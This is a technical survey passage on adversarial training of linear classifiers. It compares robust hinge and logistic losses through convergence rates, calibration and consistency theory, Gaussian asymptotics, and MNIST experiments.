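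Their argument carries over to the robust hinge loss in the l-infinity ball. Let Γ be the largest possible smallest robust margin at ‖w‖₂ = 1, and M the greatest length of a perturbed example. Every update moves w by at least ηΓ along the robust direction. It raises ‖w‖₂² by at most 2η + η²M², because only examples with a robust margin below 1 cause updates. After T updates from zero, ηΓT is therefore at most the square root of T(2η + η²M²), so

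T ≤ (M² + 2/η)/Γ².

M can grow like ε√d, so with many features this limit may be large.

### A small penalty selects the maximum margin

Adding (λ/2)‖w‖₂² to the robust hinge objective removes the ambiguity. For the ordinary hinge loss on separable data, Molitor, Needell and Ward (2019), in *Bias of Homotopic Gradient Descent for the Hinge Loss*, use the known result that every sufficiently small λ gives exactly the maximum-margin classifier. The same holds for the robust objective. Its minimiser satisfies

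λw = (1/n)·Σ_i β_i(z_i − εs).

The robust maximum-margin classifier ŵ meets this condition with β_i = nλα_i. The examples with positive α_i have a robust margin of exactly 1, where β_i can be anything from 0 to 1. So ŵ is the minimiser whenever λ ≤ 1/(n·max_i α_i).

For the two examples above, n = 2 and the largest α_i is 16, so any λ up to 1/32 gives exactly (4, 0). A larger λ gives smaller weights but less robust margin. At λ = 1/16 the minimiser is (3, 1), and the first example has a robust margin of 0.75.

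The same penalty never gives exactly this direction with logistic loss, because the second example always has a positive β₂, which keeps w₂ above zero for every λ. However, w₂'s share of the weights approaches zero as λ shrinks.

In practice the threshold for λ is unknown. Molitor and colleagues therefore reduce the penalty in stages, start each stage from the average of the weights in the previous stage, and take more steps as the penalty shrinks. For unperturbed data, they prove that the distance to the maximum-margin weights after k steps shrinks almost as fast as k^(−1/6). If the right penalty is known in advance, the rate can improve to k^(−1/2).

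Raising the threshold of the hinge loss during training is an alternative to adding a penalty. In *Implicitly Maximizing Margins with the Hinge Loss*, Lizama (2020) trains until every margin exceeds the current threshold, then raises the threshold by a fixed amount and repeats. The weights grow without bound, as they do with logistic loss. On unperturbed data, the smallest margin of the weights scaled to ‖w‖₂ = 1 approaches the maximum at a rate of n/t after t steps, compared with 1/ln t for ordinary logistic loss. The proof assumes that the examples nearest the boundary span the whole feature space, and it does not cover adversarial perturbations.

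### Speed of logistic training

For robust logistic training, the loss falls much faster than the direction converges. Charles and colleagues proved that with an l2 ball, a small enough constant step size and a start at w = 0, the robust logistic loss after t steps is at most

1/t + (1/(η(t − 1)))·(1/4 + ln²t/(γ₂ − ε)²).

If the average robust loss is below ln(2)/n, every example's robust loss is below ln 2, so every robust margin is positive. The number of steps needed to classify all the training examples robustly therefore grows only polynomially as γ₂ − ε shrinks.

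The paper contrasts this with ordinary gradient descent, which can take exponentially long to reach the same Euclidean distance. In its example, there is a single input (1, 0) labelled +1, and training starts at w = (0, a). Ordinary training never changes the second weight, while the first grows roughly like ln t. Reaching distance ε requires w₁ = εa/√(1 − ε²), which takes about exp(εa/√(1 − ε²)) steps. The paper states a larger number, exp(a/(1 − ε)), which doesn't follow from this calculation, but the growth is still exponential in a. Robust training adds a term −εw/‖w‖₂ to the update, which shrinks the unhelpful second weight directly. The exponential delay depends on a bad starting point, since ordinary training from w = 0 would give a weight vector in the right direction after one step.

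Charles and colleagues also show that the way the weights are updated matters. Suppose each round adds adversarial examples to a collection and then fits any classifier that separates everything collected so far. In the worst case, the classifier's distance to the original examples stays small for a number of rounds exponential in the number of features.

Li and colleagues extended the analysis to l-infinity and other lp balls, and to the direction of the weights. For exponential loss, they showed that the robust loss converges at a rate of ln²t/t. The cosine of the angle to the robust direction approaches 1 with an error of order 1/ln t, so the distance between the two unit vectors is of order 1/√(ln t). Their guarantee requires step sizes that shrink exponentially with √d, which makes them far smaller than those used in practice for images.

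Feng and Paudice later removed that restriction for the l-infinity ball. They proved that, with any constant step size, the distance to the robust direction is at most of order ln ln t/ln t.

| Work | Ball | Step size | Robust loss after t steps | Distance to the robust direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles and colleagues | l2 | small | ln²t/t | – |
| Li and colleagues | lp, including l-infinity | exponentially small in √d | ln²t/t | 1/√(ln t) |
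| Feng and Paudice | l-infinity | any constant | 1/t, up to logarithmic factors | ln ln t/ln t |

Their two-example data set shows that the new rate cannot be improved in general. The first weight grows like 4 ln t, which makes the factor exp(−w₁/4) in the update proportional to 1/t. The second weight grows at a rate proportional to exp(−w₂/4)/t, so exp(w₂/4) grows like ln t and w₂ like 4 ln ln t. The ratio w₂/w₁ therefore behaves like ln ln t/ln t. This ratio tends to zero, so the second weight is zero in the limiting direction even though w₂ itself grows without bound.

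Ignoring constants, the ratio is about 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion, which correspond to angles of about 11 and 7 degrees. For comparison, the robust and ordinary directions are only 27 degrees apart. A classifier trained for a realistic number of steps may therefore still be far from the limit, even if its robust loss is tiny.

### A lower bound on the loss

The constants in the 1/t rate for the loss depend on the data set, and Feng and Paudice proved that no such rate holds for all data sets at once. For any ε between 0 and 2 and any number of steps T above 64/ε, they constructed robustly separable data on which the robust logistic loss after T steps is still above a positive constant that depends only on ε. The result holds for every constant step size.

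The construction uses one example with label +1. Its first feature is 2, and its other 16T⁴ features all equal 1/(4T²), far below ε. The robust direction puts all the weight on the first feature. Gradient descent makes the weight on each small feature jump back and forth across zero, because the gradient changes sign at the corner in ‖w‖₁. These weights are individually small, but together they greatly increase ‖w‖₁ and so the margin drop. A smaller step size would reduce the jumps, but the first weight would then grow too slowly to bring the loss down within T steps.

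The loss on these data also increases infinitely often during training, whereas in ordinary logistic regression it eventually decreases at every step. Feng and Paudice cite work by Wu and colleagues showing that, in ordinary logistic regression, a large step size chosen for the planned number of steps T can reduce the loss to the order of 1/T², up to logarithmic factors.

For ε = 1 and T = 100, the constructed example has 1.6 billion features. The data change with T, so the result doesn't contradict the convergence of training on any fixed data set. The result also applies only to plain gradient descent on the robust objective. The reformulation by Ribeiro and colleagues, which moves the norm into a constraint, would set the weights of the small features to exactly zero at the first step and keep them there.

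## Error on new data

For a new example, the robust error is the probability that m ≤ r, which means that some perturbation in the ball causes a mistake. Both robust objectives limit this error from above. When the robust margin m − r is zero or negative, the worst-case hinge loss is at least 1 and the worst-case logistic loss is at least log 2. Averaging over the population gives

- robust error ≤ average worst-case hinge loss
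- robust error ≤ (average worst-case logistic loss)/0.693.

If some linear classifier is robustly correct on every example in the population, scaling up its weights brings both average losses to zero. Minimising either objective over the whole population then also brings the robust error to zero. Frank (2025) notes in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* that this kind of bound carries over to the adversarial setting for any loss that decreases to zero.

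The bounds are of little use when no classifier is robust on every example. In the earlier one-feature example, the input times its label is 1 or 3. If the two values are equally likely and ε = 2.5, then w = 1 gives robust margins of −1.5 and 0.5, so the robust error is 50%. But both objectives are lowest at w = 0, where every score is zero and the robust error is 100%. No positive weight can protect the example with value 1, and any positive weight raises the loss on that example by more than it lowers the loss on the other.

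### Calibration

Calibration theory analyzes this failure one input at a time. Each loss is averaged over the two possible labels of an input x, which belongs to class +1 with probability η and to class −1 otherwise. If the surrogate loss is calibrated, then for every x and η, any model whose average surrogate loss at x is close enough to the minimum also has an average robust 0–1 loss close to the minimum there.

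In *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, Bao and colleagues proved that no convex loss is calibrated over linear models, assuming an l2 ball, weights of Euclidean length 1, no bias and inputs of length at most 1. *A Finer Calibration Analysis for Adversarial Robustness* uses the same setting for its negative result on worst-case losses. Because the length of w is fixed, the margin always drops by r = ε. The worst-case loss is therefore the original loss evaluated at a margin reduced by ε, so a convex loss remains convex.

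The proof considers an input whose label is a coin toss, with η = 1/2. If its score is s, the average worst-case loss is

½ℓ(s − r) + ½ℓ(−s − r).

This is a convex function of s that is the same for s and −s, so it has a minimum at s = 0. But a score of zero is the worst choice for robustness, because the adversary can cause an error whichever label is correct. A score larger than r in absolute value is robustly correct for one of the two labels. With r = 0.5, the averages are:

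| Worst-case loss | Score 0 | Score 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Hinge | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Logistic | 0.974 | 1.048 |
| ρ-margin, ρ = 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 |

The hinge loss is the same for both scores, while the logistic loss is lower for the worse one. The argument depends on the ball only through r, so it also holds for the l-infinity ball if we fix ‖w‖₁ = 1 instead of ‖w‖₂ = 1.

### Limited label noise

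The tie in the hinge loss matters when labels are less random. Massart's noise condition requires that, for some ξ > 0, |2η − 1| ≥ ξ at every input, which rules out labels that are close to a coin toss. Under this condition, Bao and colleagues proved that the hinge loss is calibrated for every ξ > 0, while the ordinary logistic loss is calibrated for ξ > tanh(ε/2).

The score log(η/(1 − η)) minimises the average logistic loss, and the prediction is robust only if this score exceeds ε. The threshold for the more likely class's probability is therefore 52.5% when ε = 0.1 and 88% when ε = 2.

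Training on the worst-case logistic loss lowers the threshold. Setting the derivative of the average worst-case loss to zero shows that the best score exceeds r when

η/(1 − η) > 1 + tanh(r).

The right-hand side is always below 2, so a probability of 2/3 is enough at any radius. At r = 2, the threshold is about 66%. The worst-case logistic loss therefore still fails near η = 1/2, but over a narrower range than the ordinary logistic loss when the radius is large.

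### Conflicting results on the sigmoid loss

*Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (2022) shows that the sigmoid and ramp losses, which are not convex, are not calibrated either. For both, ℓ(s) + ℓ(−s) is the same at every score, so when the two labels are equally likely, minimizing the loss does not push the score away from zero. Bao and colleagues found that shifting the sigmoid by any positive amount makes it calibrated for weights of length 1. A worst-case loss is also a shifted loss, but *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* shows that the worst-case sigmoid gives no useful bound on robust error for most kinds of model used in practice.

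The conflict probably depends on whether the length of the weights is fixed. If ‖w‖ is fixed, so is the shift r, and scores far from zero give a lower average loss. But if training can shrink the weights, r shrinks too, and w = 0 has the lowest average loss for a coin-toss label. The ρ-margin loss avoids this problem because its average is 1 at w = 0 and falls to 1/2 when the weights are large enough.

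### Consistency

Calibration concerns each input separately, but a linear classifier uses the same weights for all inputs. A loss is consistent if the robust error always approaches its lowest value when the loss's population average approaches the lowest value that linear classifiers can reach. Bao and colleagues originally stated in their paper that calibration implies consistency. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021) disproved this in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*. Bao and colleagues then rewrote their paper, withdrawing the statement and correcting their definition of calibration.

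Awasthi and colleagues went further and proved that no continuous loss of the margin is consistent over linear models with weights of length 1. The same holds for the worst-case version of any such loss that never rises with the margin. Their proof starts from labels that a linear classifier w* predicts perfectly, then flips some at random. The probability of a flip varies by region so that w* still has the lowest robust error, but every continuous loss favours a different classifier.

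They also simulated a simpler example, with inputs distributed uniformly on the unit circle. The label is +1 in the right half, −1 in the lower left quarter, and −1 with probability 3/4 in the upper left quarter. The adversary has an l2 radius of 0.707. The lowest robust error is 50%, for weights at an angle of 0.785 radians.

| Loss | Calibrated? | Angle of the weights | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
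| Hinge | no | 0.142 | 52.57% |
| Logistic | no | 0.141 | 52.58% |
| Ramp | yes | 0.129 | 52.63% |

All three losses give almost the same classifier. Because the weights and inputs have length at most 1, every margin is at most 1, where the hinge loss is linear. Minimising it then means pointing w in the direction of the average of yx, which is proportional to (7, 1) and has an angle of 0.142. The logistic loss is nearly linear over the same range.

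This example is a weak argument against robust training for two reasons. First, the hinge classifier's ordinary error is also higher than necessary, 9.6% compared with 6.25% for the best linear classifier, so the inconsistency doesn't come only from the adversary. Second, the example fixes the length of the weights. The average of yx has length 0.56, which is less than the radius, so by the l2 version of the threshold for zero weights, robust training without the length constraint would return w = 0 for both losses.

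In another simulation, Awasthi and colleagues used data that the classifier (1, 0) separates robustly at an l2 radius of 0.1. Training with hinge or logistic loss while constraining the weights to length 1 still left a robust error of about 8%. Removing the constraint solves this problem. The classifier (1, 0) gives every perturbed example a margin of at least 0.009, so multiplying its weights by 112 raises every robust margin above 1. This brings the robust hinge objective to zero, which guarantees zero robust error.

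### Which distributions cause trouble

The known counterexamples are rather special. Frank describes one that applies to classifiers of any form. Both classes are uniformly distributed on the same ball of radius ε, and the classifier is a function that is slightly positive everywhere except at the centre, where it is slightly negative. The adversary can move any point to the centre or away from it, so the robust error is 100%, while a constant prediction has a robust error of 50%. Yet for any convex loss, the function's worst-case loss can be arbitrarily close to the minimum achievable.

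*Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) studies when convex losses fail in this way. Frank explains that if the data have a probability density, a convex loss that is consistent without an adversary fails only when essentially different classifiers achieve the lowest robust error. An equivalent condition for success is that, after some optimal attack, the two classes are almost never equally likely at the same point. These results cover all measurable functions, so they do not settle the question for linear classifiers, which may not include the best robust classifier.

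Frank also bounds how quickly the robust error falls as the surrogate loss approaches its minimum. The bound generalises a known result for ordinary error. If η always differs from 1/2 by at least α, then

excess error ≤ (excess surrogate loss)/(ℓ(0) − C(½ − α)),

where C(η) is the lowest average loss for a label with probability η. For the hinge loss C(η) is 2·min(η, 1 − η), and for the logistic loss it is the entropy of the label. The multipliers are then:

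| Probability of the likelier class, at least | Hinge | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1.44 |
| 75% | 2 | 7.6 |
| 60% | 5 | 49.7 |

In the adversarial version, the noise condition applies to the data after an optimal attack. The hinge loss has the better guarantee when labels are noisy, because its minimum for a noisy label is further below ℓ(0). Its error is not necessarily lower, because the guarantees are upper bounds and the two losses approach their minima at different speeds.

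### Gaussian data

Suppose that the features of an example with label y are normally distributed, with mean yμ and independent noise of variance 1. The robust margin of a new example is then normal, with mean w·μ − ε‖w‖₁ and standard deviation ‖w‖₂. For a fixed ‖w‖₂, the weights that maximize this mean minimize both the robust error and the average of any loss that falls with the margin, including cross-entropy and hinge loss.

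With unlimited data, minimizing either the hinge or the logistic loss gives the direction of the best robust linear classifier, provided ε is smaller than the largest entry of μ in absolute value. This direction is the soft-thresholded class mean from *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*. The losses are not calibrated on this model because some inputs are equally likely to have either label, but this does not change the result for linear classifiers, which cannot adjust their scores at those inputs separately.

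The two losses can give different results when data are limited. Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, and Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi both derive the exact error for large training sets in which the number of examples n grows in proportion to the number of features d. They reduce training to an optimisation problem with a handful of scalar unknowns. Three numbers from its solution determine the robust error: the size of the weights' component along μ, the size of their component in other directions, and their l1 norm. Both groups set ε = ε₀/√d for l-infinity attacks to keep the adversary's effect comparable across dimensions.

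### How the loss enters

In this theory, the loss appears only through its Moreau envelope, a smoothed version defined by

e(u; κ) = min over t of [(u − t)²/(2κ) + ℓ(t)], with κ > 0.

Roughly, u is the robust margin that an example would have if training had left it out, and the minimising t is its robust margin after training has included it. Including the example lowers its loss, but the quadratic term makes large changes expensive. The parameter κ measures how strongly a single example can influence its own margin, and it shrinks as n/d grows. For κ = 1:

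| Robust margin if left out, u | After hinge training, t | After logistic training, t |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| −2 | −1 | −1.23 |

Hinge training leaves large margins alone and moves many others to exactly 1. Logistic training changes every margin by an amount that depends on the slope of the loss.

The envelope matters only when the training data are not robustly separable. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi prove that Gaussian data are robustly separable with probability approaching 1 when n/d is below a threshold, and are not when it is above. Their formula gives a threshold of about 3.7 examples per feature when ‖μ‖₂ = 1 and there is no adversary, and an adversary lowers it.

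Below the threshold, their error formula describes the robust maximum-margin classifier and does not depend on the loss. They list the hinge loss among those for which gradient descent converges to this classifier, but hinge training converges to it only with a small l2 penalty. With that penalty, cross-entropy and hinge loss give the same classifier and so the same error on new data.

### What the curves show

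Taheri and colleagues plot results for the hinge loss with a small l2 penalty, 200 features and ‖μ‖₂ = 1. Simulated training agrees closely with the theory. The robust error keeps falling as n/d grows, drops sharply just after the data stop being robustly separable, and approaches the lowest possible value. They tested attacks with ε₀ = 0.5 and 0.9. In most cases, the best training radius was larger than the attack radius, especially when data were scarce. The best training radius fell as n/d grew, which fits the result for unlimited data, where training at the attack radius is optimal.

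Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi compare accuracy across training radii for l-infinity attacks, using 400 features and 100 runs per point. While the data are robustly separable, a larger radius lowers accuracy on unmodified examples. Once the radius is too large for robust separability, this accuracy first recovers, then falls again, and the turning point depends on n/d. Under l2 attacks, the radius does not affect accuracy on unmodified examples while the data are robustly separable, because the direction of the maximum-margin classifier does not change.

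Neither of these sets of l-infinity curves compares the hinge loss with the logistic loss. Taheri and colleagues name the best choice of loss as an open question. For large n/d, though, a standard calculation gives an answer for this Gaussian model. The squared error in the direction of the weights is proportional to

E[ℓ′²] / (‖w‖₂²·E[ℓ″]²),

where E averages over robust margins at the population minimum, and ℓ′ and ℓ″ are the slope and curvature of the loss. The numerator is the noise that each example adds, and the denominator reflects how firmly the data fix the weights. For the hinge loss, all the curvature is at the corner, so E[ℓ″] is the probability density of the robust margin at 1.

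In this calculation, the l-infinity adversary replaces μ with the soft-thresholded mean on the features that keep a nonzero weight, and the noise stays the same. Robust training therefore behaves like ordinary training on a weaker signal. The table assumes that the entries of μ are normally distributed with variance 1/d, as in both groups' plots.

| ε₀ | Robust accuracy of the best ordinary classifier | Best robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of the best robust classifier | Extra examples that hinge training needs |
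|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 72.6% | 74.1% | 83.0% | 16% |
| 0.9 | 61.1% | 66.7% | 80.2% | 13% |

The last column gives how many more examples hinge training needs to come equally close to the best robust accuracy. Logistic training has a modest advantage because the logistic loss matches the true label probabilities in this model. The advantage shrinks as the adversary gets stronger, since more of the robust margins then lie where the hinge and logistic losses are both nearly linear. The calculation doesn't apply near the separability threshold, and other distributions could favour the hinge loss.

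### Experiments

Few studies directly compare linear classifiers trained on the two robust objectives, and the clearest comparison uses an l2 adversary rather than an l-infinity one. Bao and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the digit 0 from each other digit in MNIST and measured the robust error at a radius of 0.1. They fixed the combined length of the weights and bias at 1 and shifted the losses by 0.5, which is close to robust training at a radius of 0.5. They ran 50 trials for each loss and pair of digits.

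| Digits | Ramp | Sigmoid | Hinge | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 3.4% | 1.7% | 8.7% | 32.1% |
| 0 and 4 | 6.9% | 9.3% | 7.2% | 26.9% |
| 0 and 5 | 23.3% | 34.0% | 23.3% | 26.9% |
| 0 and 8 | 9.6% | 12.3% | 10.0% | 26.3% |
| Average of all nine pairs | 10.3% | 13.0% | 11.4% | 28.6% |

The hinge loss had a lower robust error than the logistic loss on all nine pairs. It also came close to the ramp loss on most pairs and beat the sigmoid loss on seven, although the shifted sigmoid is calibrated and the hinge is not. Bao and colleagues conclude that the non-convex losses, especially the ramp loss, outperform the convex ones, but the individual results support this less clearly.

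Neither the hinge loss nor the logistic loss is calibrated, so lack of calibration can't explain the gap between them either. In the simulations by Awasthi and colleagues, which also fixed the length of the weights, the two losses gave nearly identical classifiers. The large gap on MNIST may therefore be due more to the training procedure than to the losses.

A simulation in the same paper gave a similar result. Bao and colleagues drew two classes from normal distributions centred at (0.3, 0.3) and (−0.3, −0.3), with a standard deviation of 0.1. They trained on 500 points for 3,000 steps with a fixed step size. Hinge training came close to the lowest robust error, but logistic training did not. According to the argument for Gaussian data, the best robust classifier minimises the population logistic loss here, even with weights of fixed length. The excess error from logistic training must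 therefore come from the limited sample or the optimisation.

They then relabelled the positive points closest to the boundary as negative. In an illustration with such data, the best hinge classifier left 10.4% of points within 0.1 of its boundary, compared with 1.2% for the best ramp classifier. The hinge classifier made fewer errors without an attack but more under attack. The theory predicts trouble for data of this kind because many points near the best robust boundary have uncertain labels.

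To choose between the two losses for a particular data set, one can compute each classifier's exact robust accuracy on held-out examples. A fair test would not constrain the length of the weight vector, would run both solvers to convergence, and would tune the training radius separately for each loss, since the best training radius can differ from the attack radius.
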